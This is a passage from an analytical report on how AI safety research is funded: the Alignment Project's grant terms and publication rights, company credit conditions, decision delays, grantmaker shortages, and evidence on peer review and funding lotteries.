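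Monthly payments give the ministry, DSIT, regular contact with the work. DSIT pays in arrears, once it is satisfied that the grantee has carried out the work and paid for it. A university claims its June costs by the tenth working day of July, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. Even if DSIT approves the claim at once, the money for June's salaries may not arrive until mid-August. In exceptional cases AISI may allow one payment in advance.

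Each claim also depends on a report against agreed milestones. This suits a team building software to a plan better than it suits exploratory research, where a surprising result in the second month can make the remaining milestones pointless. The researcher can then either ask DSIT to change them or carry on with work she no longer believes in. The programme does cover all eligible costs, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, so grantees don't need a second donor to make up the difference, unlike with some council grants.

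DSIT lets grantees spend the money on giving evidence to parliamentary committees and offering independent, evidence-based advice to government, but not on lobbying. For example, a researcher who finds that a proposed law would miss a dangerous kind of model could use the grant to present that finding to officials, but not to campaign for an amendment.

### Who can publish and who owns the results

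Two applicants asked AISI whether they would need a funder's approval to publish. AISI said this would depend on the project and the funder, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Another applicant asked which organisation was ultimately paying. The answer was a coalition led by AISI, which DSIT funds. This was accurate but didn't tell applicants whose contract they would be signing. They had to decide what to study before they knew who, if anyone, could restrict publication.

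The example agreement for DSIT's own grants does not require grantees to submit papers for approval. Grantees may use the money to publish and publicise their results, but they must acknowledge DSIT's support when they do.

The confidentiality clause should not block most papers, though it leaves some doubt. Grantees may not disclose confidential information belonging to DSIT without its written consent. The definition of confidential information includes anything the parties develop during the project, which is broad enough to cover the findings, but the ban applies only to information that belongs to DSIT, and the agreement gives grantees ownership of the material they produce. The clause would be harder to apply where government staff contributed to the research, for instance if a sponsor designed part of an experiment or AISI shared data about a model that a company hasn't released.

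In return for the grant, DSIT receives a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the material in support of other projects. It can publish the work itself or pass the rights on to others. This makes it harder for anyone to suppress a finding, since both the researcher and DSIT can release it. DSIT could also pass a useful safety method on to an AI company.

A start-up that joins the Alignment Project may receive venture capital instead of a grant, which gives an investor a share of the business. AISI warned that such projects may have extra restrictions on commercial or sensitive information. The investor, much like a drug trial's sponsor, has a financial interest in the results. If a start-up sells a tool for detecting deceptive models, a paper showing that the tool often fails will reduce the value of the investor's shares.

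The AI Security Institute told applicants that the other backers of nonprofit projects may use their own agreements. One of them, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is a British government body that funds speculative research. Its standard agreement also prevents grantees from changing a project without written permission, though ARIA may use different terms for this programme. A reader who sees only "funded by the Alignment Project" at the end of a paper can't tell which contract applied. Researchers could fix this by naming the backer that paid them.

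### How the other grants compare

AISI's earlier programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, has different terms, although much of the money comes from the same government. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* states that the organisers could use partial randomisation to decide which applications reached the expert panel. If they had, no official could have fully controlled the shortlist, though AISI would still have made the final choice.

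Its publication rule is nearly the opposite of a veto. Grantees own their results but must make every reasonable effort to share them with the public and must release any software under an open-source licence, unless UKRI agrees otherwise in writing. A researcher with an awkward finding can cite her contract as a reason to publish it. The Alignment Project could copy this clause for all of its backers, but it would need an exception for details that could help an attacker, such as a working method for getting a model to design a weapon.

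The funders control the work closely. Grantees send progress reports every quarter, attend regular meetings and take part in AISI's workshops. The funders can suspend a grant if reports are late or project officers judge them unacceptable. They grant extensions only in exceptional circumstances, and grantees must report any change in spending of more than 5%. AISI also said it would judge the first phase partly by whether it identified promising directions for larger grants in the second. This gives researchers a reason to describe their results as promising, because a team that shows its own idea doesn't work has no obvious claim on the next round, even though its finding is useful.

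NSF's programme kept a donor out of the selection in another way. Open Philanthropy committed its money at the beginning but had no vote on the awards. An early gift can therefore be as safe as a late one if the donor gives up the right to score proposals. Anthropic and the other early backers of the Alignment Project could offer the same assurance by saying publicly that they didn't use their right to apply their own criteria.

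Ordinary NSF and UKRI grants involve no outside donor. Both funders expect grantees to publish, and the university normally keeps ownership of the results. The funders exert control mainly by choosing which projects to support. To get a grant for AI safety research, applicants have to convince reviewers from the wider field that the subject is worthwhile. A company can't easily influence those reviewers, but the reviewers may know little about AI safety or doubt that it matters.

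The AI Safety Fund lost its independent administrator when the Meridian Institute closed, so the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, now runs it. The fund can pay for tests of those companies' models. This doesn't mean that the companies read proposals or papers, but an applicant who plans to test one of their products has a reason to ask who will see her proposal. The Forum could answer by publishing a rule that keeps company staff out of both selection and review.

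Philanthropic funders tend to keep the decision in-house, as Coefficient Giving did in its 2025 call. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* describes a slightly more divided process. Staff at the institute, an American nonprofit, read every proposal first, reject any outside its four chosen areas, and send the strong ones to technical advisers. A small staff can decide quickly, but a few people's blind spots then affect the whole portfolio. Researchers' usual protection is that they can apply to another foundation, which helps only if that foundation has different views.

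### Company credits and access to models

Grants of computing credits are often small, and their conditions get less attention than those of cash grants. Thinking Machines Lab has sole discretion over who receives its Tinker credits, and its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) gives the company far more control over publication than DSIT's agreement gives the British government.

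Recipients must send the company a copy of any work that uses its materials or mentions it, and they may not publish until the company approves in writing. The clause sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusal. Since Tinker is the company's own service, the rule probably covers most papers from the programme. It also applies to researchers who disclose their funding, because acknowledging the credits means mentioning the company. The wording of the acknowledgement needs approval too.

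The company may have had modest aims in writing this rule. It encourages recipients to publish, and it requires them to release what they publish under an open licence. When it announced the grants, it invited research into how much harm its kind of model could do after release, and it welcomed negative results. A firm also has good reason to check that a paper doesn't reveal trade secrets or personal data. But a much narrower rule would be enough for that, such as one giving the company 30 days to ask for the removal of confidential details, with no right to block the rest.

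Under the terms, disputes go to confidential arbitration in San Francisco, so the public might never hear about a disagreement between a recipient and the company over a paper. The company can also ask for an order to stop a breach, and recipients agree to cover its losses from legal claims over their work. A university with its own lawyers can sign a separate agreement that overrides these terms, which gives it an advantage over an independent researcher who accepts them as written.

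Researchers can avoid the grant terms because the company has released the weights of its Inkling models. A team can turn down the credits, run the model on rented computers, and publish without the approval those terms require. It would then pay up to $50,000 for computing. Researchers don't have this option with a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's own service.

Access to a closed model usually depends on the developer's terms of use. These typically forbid attempts to get around safeguards or produce dangerous material, but a safety researcher may need to do both. If the company's monitoring system flags her account, the company may suspend it halfway through an experiment. She then can't finish the tests, and other researchers can't easily repeat them. A grant doesn't necessarily exempt her from these terms. Recipients of Tinker credits, for example, remain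 subject to the ordinary terms of the Thinking Machines Lab services they use.

Suspensions can also bias the published record. Suppose ten teams test a model for dangerous answers, and the company automatically suspends the three that obtain the most. The other seven publish. Someone who averages their results will think the model is safer than it is, even though nobody at the company has read any of the papers. This is a selection effect like those in the formal models, but caused by account monitoring instead of grant money.

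*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy. It asks AI companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing the companies' systems in good faith, as long as they follow agreed rules such as reporting flaws responsibly. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, the paper suggests letting universities or other trusted organisations vet people in advance, and giving suspended users a transparent way to appeal.

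These protections would help people who test models without the developer's support. They would do less for a researcher whose grant requires her to seek approval before publishing, because that requirement would still apply. A company that wanted to protect its grantees would have to change the grant terms too. Neither the protections nor the new terms would give outsiders access to unreleased models, so the company would still decide who could study a system before its release.

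Cloud credits threaten a study's independence less than model access does, because a firm that supplies the machines has less control over the study than one that supplies the model. The Alignment Project can offer up to £5 million of computing from Amazon, according to CIFAR. Amazon also sells AI models, but researchers can use rented machines to run models from many developers.

### Who decides what

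| Programme | Who sets the topics | Who picks the projects | What a funder can do after the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, grants from DSIT | AISI, though applicants can propose others | A panel and a selection board; backers may use their own criteria | Change or end the project; no approval of papers |
| Alignment Project, other backers | The same | The same | Depends on the backer's agreement |
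| Systemic AI Safety Grants | AISI, within a broad scope | AISI, advised by outside experts | Suspend payment over poor reports; grantees must share results |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF | NSF, advised by outside experts | Open Philanthropy sees the annual and final reports |
| Ordinary council grants | Mostly the applicant | The council, after peer review | NSF can delay payment when reports are late |
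| AI Safety Fund | The fund, in its calls | The fund, first under the Meridian Institute and now under the Frontier Model Forum | The companies' industry body runs any later rounds |
| Coefficient Giving's technical call | Its staff | Its staff | The same staff can decide on further grants |
| Tinker research credits | The applicant, with suggestions from the company | Thinking Machines Lab | Block papers that use its materials or mention it |

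## How long funding decisions take, and why

AISI published a planned date for every stage of the Alignment Project's first round, so anyone can compare the plan with what happened. Applicants to most other programmes know only how long the funder hoped to take.

### The Alignment Project's first round

The AI Security Institute opened the call on 30 July 2025 and closed it on 10 September. It planned to give first-stage results on 17 September, collect full proposals from the shortlisted teams on 15 October, and tell them its decisions between 5 and 19 November. That would have been 56 to 70 days after the call closed.

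The UK government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, 163 days after the deadline. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, Germany, had already announced on 10 February that three of its researchers had won a two-year grant, so they waited at most 153 days. They may have known for weeks by then, because institutions often keep quiet until they have signed a contract. The 163 days are therefore only an upper limit on how long the winners waited for a decision.

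The AI Security Institute (AISI) didn't explain the gap when it announced the awards, but the number of applications may be part of the reason. AISI received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It had allowed seven days to check that applicants were eligible, carry out due diligence and judge the quality of their ideas. If two people each spent 15 minutes on every application, the reading alone would take 400 hours, a full working week for ten people.

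The fund also grew from £15 million to £27 million while applicants waited, and each of the six new backers could have added work for AISI by bringing its own criteria or contract. Politics may have affected the timing too. Ministers announced the awards, together with the pledges from OpenAI and Microsoft, as the AI Impact Summit in India was closing. Any wait for the summit would have held up researchers mainly if AISI hadn't already told them privately that they had won.

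The delay matters most for projects that depend on current models. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 in 70 days and about 2.5 in 163 days.

Although a pooled fund can be slow for people who apply at the start, it can quickly distribute money from a donor who joins near the end. The late donors' money reached researchers quickly because it went through AISI's existing process, as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported of OpenAI's share. If OpenAI had run a separate competition on AISI's planned timetable, applicants would have had to write new proposals and wait at least eight weeks after another deadline.

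AISI shortlisted 101 of the 800 or more applications and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of applicants and 59% of finalists. Its original budget of £15 million would have paid for only about 33 projects, a third of the shortlist, at the round's average of about £450,000 each. The extra money probably kept a good deal of work from being wasted, though 41 teams still spent up to four weeks developing proposals that nobody funded.

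When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the awards, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. By May 2026, AISI's grants page listed three large programmes it had run, none of which was accepting applications, according to a copy on Granted AI, a grant-listing website. By August, AISI no longer expected to hold the round that year. For a rejected applicant who had spent the spring improving a proposal for the summer round, the cancellation was a worse delay than the three months AISI lost on the first round.

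### AISI's earlier programmes

The Systemic AI Safety Grants, first called "Fast Grants", also took much longer than that name suggested. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced up to £8.5 million for them on the second day of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, told researchers in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* that the call would open "shortly" and that there would be around 20 grants.

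The programme did award 20 grants, but its name no longer included the word "fast". AISI announced the winners after it took its present name in February 2025, and its website listed their projects as under way before a webinar on 12 June. The winners were therefore announced about nine to thirteen months after Donelan's announcement. This period includes designing the programme and waiting for applications, so it isn't comparable with the Alignment Project's 163 days, which are counted from the deadline.

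The two programmes divided up the work of selection very differently.

| Programme | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded | Share of shortlist funded | Share of all applications funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | 59% | Under 7.5% |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Over 300 | 82 | 20 | 24% | Under 6.7% |

Applicants to the Alignment Project and the Systemic AI Safety Grants had about the same chance of funding. But the Alignment Project rejected seven out of eight applicants based on a short expression of interest, whereas the Systemic AI Safety Grants sent more than a quarter of applicants to the expert panel, which rejected most of them. Early rejection saves work, but it makes decisions depend more on a 500-word summary and the judgment of the AISI staff who read it.

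The AI Security Institute says that more than 150 outside reviewers produced the shortlist for the systemic programme. Outside review takes time even if each person has little to read, because a programme that wants a full set of reviews has to wait for the slowest volunteer. Suppose, for illustration, that every application needs three reviews. Each of the 150 reviewers would have about six, which is a couple of days' work. But if each review had an 80% chance of arriving on time, all three would arrive on time for only about half of the applications. For the other half, the organisers would have to chase the missing reviews, find new reviewers or proceed without a full set.

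The AI Security Institute (AISI) took applications to its Challenge Fund continuously. When the fund opened on 5 March 2025, DSIT (2025) promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, or by 28 May. AISI said individual applicants could expect an answer to their expression of interest in two to four weeks, then about two weeks of work with a research sponsor, and a decision within four weeks of submitting their full application. The total is eight to ten weeks, the same as planned for the Alignment Project.

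Three months after the launch, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported receiving over a hundred applications. It announced clearer guidance on costs and invited people to apply or reapply, but didn't mention any awards. AISI may have made some by then without announcing them, but if it had met its 12-week promise, it would have had an obvious reason to say so.

### From a decision to a working team

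According to the AI Security Institute, winners of Alignment Project funding had a week to return the signed agreement and another two weeks to start. A team notified on 19 November, the last planned date, would have started by 10 December. DSIT pays in arrears, so the money for the team's December costs might not have arrived until mid-February. Even on schedule, a team could have waited more than six months from the opening of the call for its first payment. A team that started only after the February announcement could have waited more than nine months.

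Applicants were more worried about having to start too soon. In a question included in the UK AISI document for applicants, one pointed out that a start within two weeks of the decision "does not allow time for recruitment of any researchers", so any delay in hiring would use up part of the project. Another asked whether the budget should include postdoctoral researchers, who take time to recruit, or only the professor's own hours. A third asked whether a project could start in March 2026, which turned out to be about the right date.

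A quick start suits a group that already has people on its payroll, but it is hard for a new professor with no staff. AISI made this worse by recommending that projects it funded directly last only four to six months, because few good researchers will leave a job and move city for a four-month contract. The recommendation wasn't binding, since the ELLIS researchers won two years of government money, enough for five people to work full time, but a researcher who took it literally might not have applied.

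Some of the remaining delays come from checks that protect public money or research subjects, so a funder can't simply drop them. AISI carries out due diligence on applicants. Organisations that do business had to work out whether a £315,000 threshold in the UK's subsidy rules applied to them. One applicant asked whether a project that needed ethical approval would have to wait for its funding. A funder can start most of these checks while reviewers are still reading. AISI put its due diligence in the first stage, but this means checking hundreds of applicants who will never receive a grant.

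### How other funders compare

Most funders that specialise in AI safety aim to decide within about two months.

| Programme | Target for the decision | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 4 weeks | Deadline |
| Astralis Foundation's 2026 call | Up to 8 weeks | Application |
| Alignment Project | 8–10 weeks | Deadline |
| Challenge Fund | 8–10 weeks | Application |
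| Coefficient Giving's 2025 technical call | About 2 months | Application |
| NSF | 6 months | Deadline |

The most recent of these is Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a $10 million call for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Applications close on 23 October 2026. The foundation says the first form should take less than an hour for someone who already has an idea. It expects to reply within four weeks and decide within eight.

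The targets in the middle of the table are roughly comparable because each covers the time from first application to decision, though for programmes with a single deadline they exclude any time between an early application and that deadline. NSF's target is for a different kind of process, with full peer review, and excludes the grants office's checks. EPSRC doesn't fit in the table because the wait depends on when the next suitable panel meets.

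Fixed deadlines can add more delay than slow review. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme had deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. A team that had its idea in June 2023 had to wait seven months to apply and up to six more for an answer.

The table ranks funders by how long they planned to take. After the deadline, the Alignment Project took more than twice as long as planned to make its announcement, and other funders may also have missed their targets. These figures therefore don't show that philanthropists decide faster than governments.

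Funders can also miss their targets when their normal work is interrupted. The US government shutdown in October and November 2025 stopped NSF from making new awards for about six weeks. UKRI's pauses affected medical and biological schemes, so AI safety researchers who applied to EPSRC were less likely to be affected. The AI Safety Fund announced its second round of grants six months after its administrator announced its own closure. The handover may well have slowed that round, but the dates alone don't show that it did.

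### Too few people to judge proposals

Philanthropic funders can skip outside review and pay without a ministry's approval, but they are short of grantmakers, the staff who investigate possible grants and recommend which to make. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work full time for AI safety, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it, but even double that number would be a small workforce.

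Julian Hazell worked on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years. He regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund sit in the queue too long or get rejected, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Grantmakers also advise existing grantees, write strategy memos and hire colleagues, which Hazell estimated took about a third of his time. Once he had decided a grant was worth making, he still had to persuade senior people who knew much less about the subject.

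A small shortage of staff produces long waits. If a team can investigate four proposals a month and receives five worth investigating, twelve are waiting after a year, and a new applicant waits three months before anyone starts on their proposal. After two years, the wait is six months. The team can stop the queue from growing only by hiring, spending less time on each proposal, rejecting some without fully reviewing them, or closing the call for proposals. According to Hazell, Coefficient Giving paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give its staff time to seek out projects to fund.

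That search, which Hazell calls active grantmaking, can be very fast. A grantmaker sees a gap, designs a project and offers it to someone who could run it, without waiting for a call for proposals or sorting through applications. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* quotes Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving on two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and Brewer thinks a slower funder would probably have lost them.

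But active grantmaking gives the funder more control over what people study. Grantmakers can also influence ordinary applications, for example by asking for a larger budget for one part of the project and a smaller one for another, or by tying the second half of the money to milestones. Hazell presents these as ways to improve a grant, and often they must be, but he also warns that a poorly worded email from a grantmaker "can carry more weight than you intend". When a funder closes an open call and has its staff seek out projects instead, some work will start sooner, but more of the research questions will come from the funder.

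The people who describe this shortage have reasons to emphasise it. Hazell wants more people to become grantmakers and was about to join another funder. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, discloses that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Even so, a funder looks bad when it admits to turning away good proposals unread or half-read, and several people have admitted this. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. He said that if the organisation hired one fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

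A lack of ready projects, as well as a lack of staff, sometimes limited grantmaking. Peter Favaloro, who was building a new technical grants team at Open Philanthropy before its 2025 call, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical safety grants too much. He said this was partly because people with the right technical knowledge were hard to hire. But when his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. So additional grantmakers would have had to spend much of their time helping researchers develop proposals, not just approving them.

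The supply of proposals seems to have improved since. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi (2025) compared three rounds at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks outside "recommenders" to assess its applicants. He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and in 2025 saw more good ones than the fund could support. The fund covers more than technical research, so this doesn't contradict Favaloro, but it suggests that reviewing is now more of a constraint than it was.

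At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the shortage affects the depth of review more than the waiting time. Zvi called the process "highly time constrained". He worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025 and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb. This lets a fund keep to a strict timetable, but a good project that is hard to explain may get only a brief look.

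The Long-Term Future Fund takes applications all year, so applicants don't have to wait for a call. But most of its managers have worked part time and fitted reviews around other jobs. With part-time reviewers and no deadlines, a backlog can build up. The fund has also had too many applications to explain its decisions to the people it rejected.

Delays like these affect who stays in the field. A researcher with a job offer may have two weeks to answer it, so a grant decision in the third week would come too late. 80,000 Hours describes one grantmaker who looks first for reasons to reject an application, so that weak applicants hear quickly and he can spend his time on the strong ones. A quick refusal is more useful to an applicant with another offer than a slow one with detailed comments.

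Longer grants would also reduce the number of decisions funders have to make. Sixty researchers on one-year grants need 60 decisions a year, but on three-year grants they need an average of only 20. Zvi favours unconditional support for people with good records, because he thinks people who must keep justifying their work to funders start choosing work that is easy to justify. His own anonymous donors support him this way and, he says, never try to influence his decisions, so he isn't a neutral source. A funder that chooses badly also loses more on a three-year grant. Even so, longer grants are one of the few changes that would help with both speed and independence.

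### Fast selection without written scores

Small grantmaking teams decide quickly partly because they rely on judgement. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers mostly use personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They also ask people who have worked with the applicant. They are often judging character and ability, such as whether a team can carry out its plan or whether its leader would impress politicians.

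Critics, including some rejected applicants, object that nobody outside the funder can check such decisions. An applicant who doesn't know how the funder weighs a publication record against a promising idea can't tell whether to apply, and may waste weeks on a proposal that never had a chance. The grantmaker may not know the weights either. If she has a research background, she may find research proposals easier to appreciate than plans for political advocacy, and mistake that for a difference in quality. The critics want funders to publish their criteria with points for each, score every application, and tell applicants their scores, as many traditional foundations do. A grantmaker could still overrule the total, but would have to write down why.

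The second complaint is about networks. Many people in AI safety philanthropy built their careers at the same few organisations, and much of the field's social life takes place in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. A grantmaker who asks colleagues about an applicant will hear more if they have met the applicant. If she also recruits people to run projects she has designed, she will naturally start with people she knows.

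Open Philanthropy published criteria for its AI governance grants, including the applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, but it assigned them no points and said it would weigh them as a whole. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, others may add their scores, and the average has to pass a threshold. Applicants can't learn from this process what would raise their score. The fund's managers see their differing principles as a strength, since a single scoring sheet would impose one view on all of them.

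Grantees also do whatever funders reward. If a funder rewards advocacy groups for each meeting with a legislator's office, the groups will arrange many pointless meetings. Critics reply that the funder can score the quality of the meetings too. Scoring quality works better for housing charities, where an inspector can count the beds, than for AI safety, where nobody can observe the disaster that a paper helped to prevent.

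Informal selection may also find people a points system would miss. Zvi advises donors to give where they have local knowledge, especially to work that is hard to fit into large funders' formulas. A researcher with no publications and an odd idea may score badly in any points system, though someone who has worked with her for a year may know that she is exceptional. But informal selection helps only researchers who have worked with someone who has money or influence. A mathematician in Nairobi with an equally odd idea would probably do better with a published call for applications and a 500-word form.

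Written criteria need not slow a fund down, because its staff can agree on them before the call opens. The Alignment Project's five criteria were public from the start, and its delay more likely had other causes. But AISI's experience also shows that publishing criteria leaves more unclear than the critics hope. One applicant still had to ask which of the five tended to be decisive.

The critics' case is strongest where a funder's independence is in doubt. Suppose a researcher criticises a funder's favourite safety method and then fails to win a grant from it. Her proposal may have been weak, the staff may have run out of time, or they may have disliked her conclusions. She couldn't tell which from a rejection email that gives no reasons. With a dated score for each criterion, she could at least see what the staff objected to and compare it with her proposal.

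## Experiments with faster and different ways of choosing grants

OpenAI and the AI Security Institute (AISI) have both used the name "Fast Grants" for AI safety programmes. The original Fast Grants programme funded COVID-19 research and promised decisions within two days. It is one of several experiments with grant selection that AI safety funders could learn from, though most were in medicine, astronomy and the humanities, and none tested AI safety grants.

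### Decisions in 48 hours

In March 2020, Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen worried that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was responding too slowly to the pandemic. According to Fortune (2023), scientists were still waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants to COVID-19. Collison and Cowen launched Fast Grants about ten days after having the idea.

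Scientists could ask for $10,000 to $500,000, and reviewers decided and committed the money within 48 hours of an application, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. At the NIH, 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically review a successful proposal in three phases.

The founders had made the reviewers' job easier by narrowing the call for applications. Only heads of research groups already working on COVID-19 could apply, and their projects had to be able to help within six months. Winners could spend the money however they liked but had to post their results as preprints, which anyone can read before peer review. Few AI safety grants give researchers as much freedom after the award.

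The founders of Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 in the first week, according to RealKM (2021). During 2020 they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants. One went to SalivaDirect, a COVID-19 test developed at Yale, whose school of public health had not provided money in time.

The founders later surveyed the recipients. In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), Cowen reported that 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they had permanent, unrestricted funding. More than 55% said they spent over a quarter of their working hours on grant applications.

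These answers are weak evidence of what the fund achieved. The recipients were answering people who had just funded them and might do so again, and only 81 answered the question about unrestricted funding. Nobody can observe what they would have done without the grant, and they may have underestimated their chances of finding money elsewhere. The founders could have checked by asking rejected applicants whether they had done their projects anyway. If half of them had, the 64% figure would look far too high.

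The answers about unrestricted funding have a different weakness, because people often predict their own behaviour badly. Still, if even half of those who said "a lot" were right, ordinary grants were keeping many successful scientists from the work they thought best.

When a company releases a new model, an AI safety fund could copy Fast Grants' narrow call by inviting only teams that already have working test software and staff, and deciding in two days. But Fast Grants never compared its choices with those of a slower panel, so we can't tell from its record how much quality a funder gives up for speed.

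### How far reviewers agree

The case for slow review depends on whether it picks better projects. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier and colleagues, 2018) recreated the NIH's process with 43 reviewers and 25 cancer research applications. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications.

All 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with one another. Reviewers may find it easier to spot bad ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap arises because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often agree on a rejection by chance.

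Choosing different reviewers seems unlikely to solve the problem. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined factors including reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to each other, and found that most had small effects.

Adding reviewers does help, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If single reviewers agree with each other at a level *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers is

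*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The UK Metascience Unit runs experiments on how the British government funds research. In a trial described in its *A year in metascience (2025)*, agreement rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. The 0.4 implies that *r* is about 0.18, and the formula then predicts 0.67 for nine reviewers, close to the measured 0.7.

Nine reviews for each of the Alignment Project's 101 finalists would have meant 909 reviews, or about 45 per person for a panel of 20 experts. With so few qualified reviewers, an AI safety fund can't easily make scores more reliable by adding reviews, and it should be wary of treating small differences in score as meaningful.

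### Whether scores predict results

Agreement among reviewers would matter less if their scores predicted which projects succeed. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers, even after controlling for the applicants' past record.

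Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20% and found that scores within this group barely predicted which grants were productive.

Both results can be true because the studies covered different ranges of scores. Li and Agha included grants with much worse scores, which the NIH could afford to fund in some years. If reviewers can tell a poor proposal from a good one but not a good one from an excellent one, scores will predict results over the wide range but not the narrow one. Fang and colleagues chose the narrow range because success rates had fallen so far that most real decisions are now made within it.

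An AI safety fund makes both kinds of decision. When AISI cut more than 800 applications to 101, it was mostly making the kind that reviewers seem able to make. Choosing 60 of those 101 was closer to the kind that Fang and colleagues found reviewers make badly, which suggests spending less time on it.

Both studies covered only funded grants, and nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have produced. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoided this problem by studying papers instead of proposals. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers, many of which later appear elsewhere.

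Wang took 10,625 rejected papers and examined which ones the conference should have added if it had 10% more places. Picking the papers with the highest average scores worked better than picking at random. It also beat picking papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, by 7.75 percentile points in later citations. Papers with one such reviewer did about as well as papers picked at random.

This weakens the case for the "golden ticket", a rule that lets one reviewer force through a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used the rule since 2017, and the NSF's budget request for 2027 proposes trials of it. But a reviewer who can use a ticket only once may choose more carefully than one who is just giving a high score. Wang could also verify later citations for only about 70% of the eligible papers.

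Of the fields in these studies, machine learning is the closest to AI safety, but citations are a poor measure of safety research. A paper showing why a popular safety method fails may annoy the people most likely to cite it, so a panel's average score could predict citations well and still undervalue that paper.

### Drawing lots

According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), most partial lotteries give every proposal above the quality threshold the same chance of funding, so a proposal that every reviewer rated highly can lose to one that barely passed.

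Heyard and colleagues designed a narrower lottery for the Swiss National Science Foundation. The foundation funds clearly strong proposals, rejects clearly weak ones, and draws lots only among those near the cut-off whose rankings are too uncertain to tell them apart. Many proposals may fall into this last group. Wang cites an Australian analysis which found that 59% of funded grants would sometimes have been rejected if different reviewers had scored them.

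New Zealand's Health Research Council awards grants by lottery in one scheme, after reviewers have checked each proposal. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, and 63% favoured the lottery for that scheme while 25% opposed it. Most said it hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, which counts against the contest model's prediction that people will put less work into qualifying for a draw. However, applicants may misjudge their own effort, and the survey had no comparison group.

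The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its £10,000 Small Research Grants by lottery since 2022. According to its *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023), academics first check that each application meets a quality threshold, much as they did before the lottery. Times Higher Education reported that researchers from ethnic minorities won 27% of awards in the first two rounds, up from 18% under the old scheme.

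Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that many more people from ethnic minorities applied when grants were awarded by lottery. The lottery may therefore have changed who won mainly by changing who thought it worth applying, rather than by removing bias among the old reviewers. A fund that wants ideas from outside its usual circle would still welcome that effect.

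More applications also mean more work for assessors, and reducing that work was one of the British Academy's aims. The draw takes minutes, but assessors still have to judge every application against the threshold, so a lottery saves only the time a funder would have spent ranking and debating those that pass. The UK Metascience Unit, which ran its own simulations and trials of lotteries near the cut-off, judged that there was too little evidence to call lotteries highly effective.

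For AI safety, the better argument for a lottery is independence. Once a proposal has passed the threshold, no donor can drop it because its author criticised the donor's favourite method, and rejected applicants have less reason to suspect that this happened. This protection fails if the donor's own staff decide which proposals pass. Bad luck also matters more when grants are larger. The Alignment Project's grants average about £450,000, so a funder awarding grants of that size by the British Academy's method would be leaving about 45 times as much money to chance in each draw.

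### Applicants who review each other

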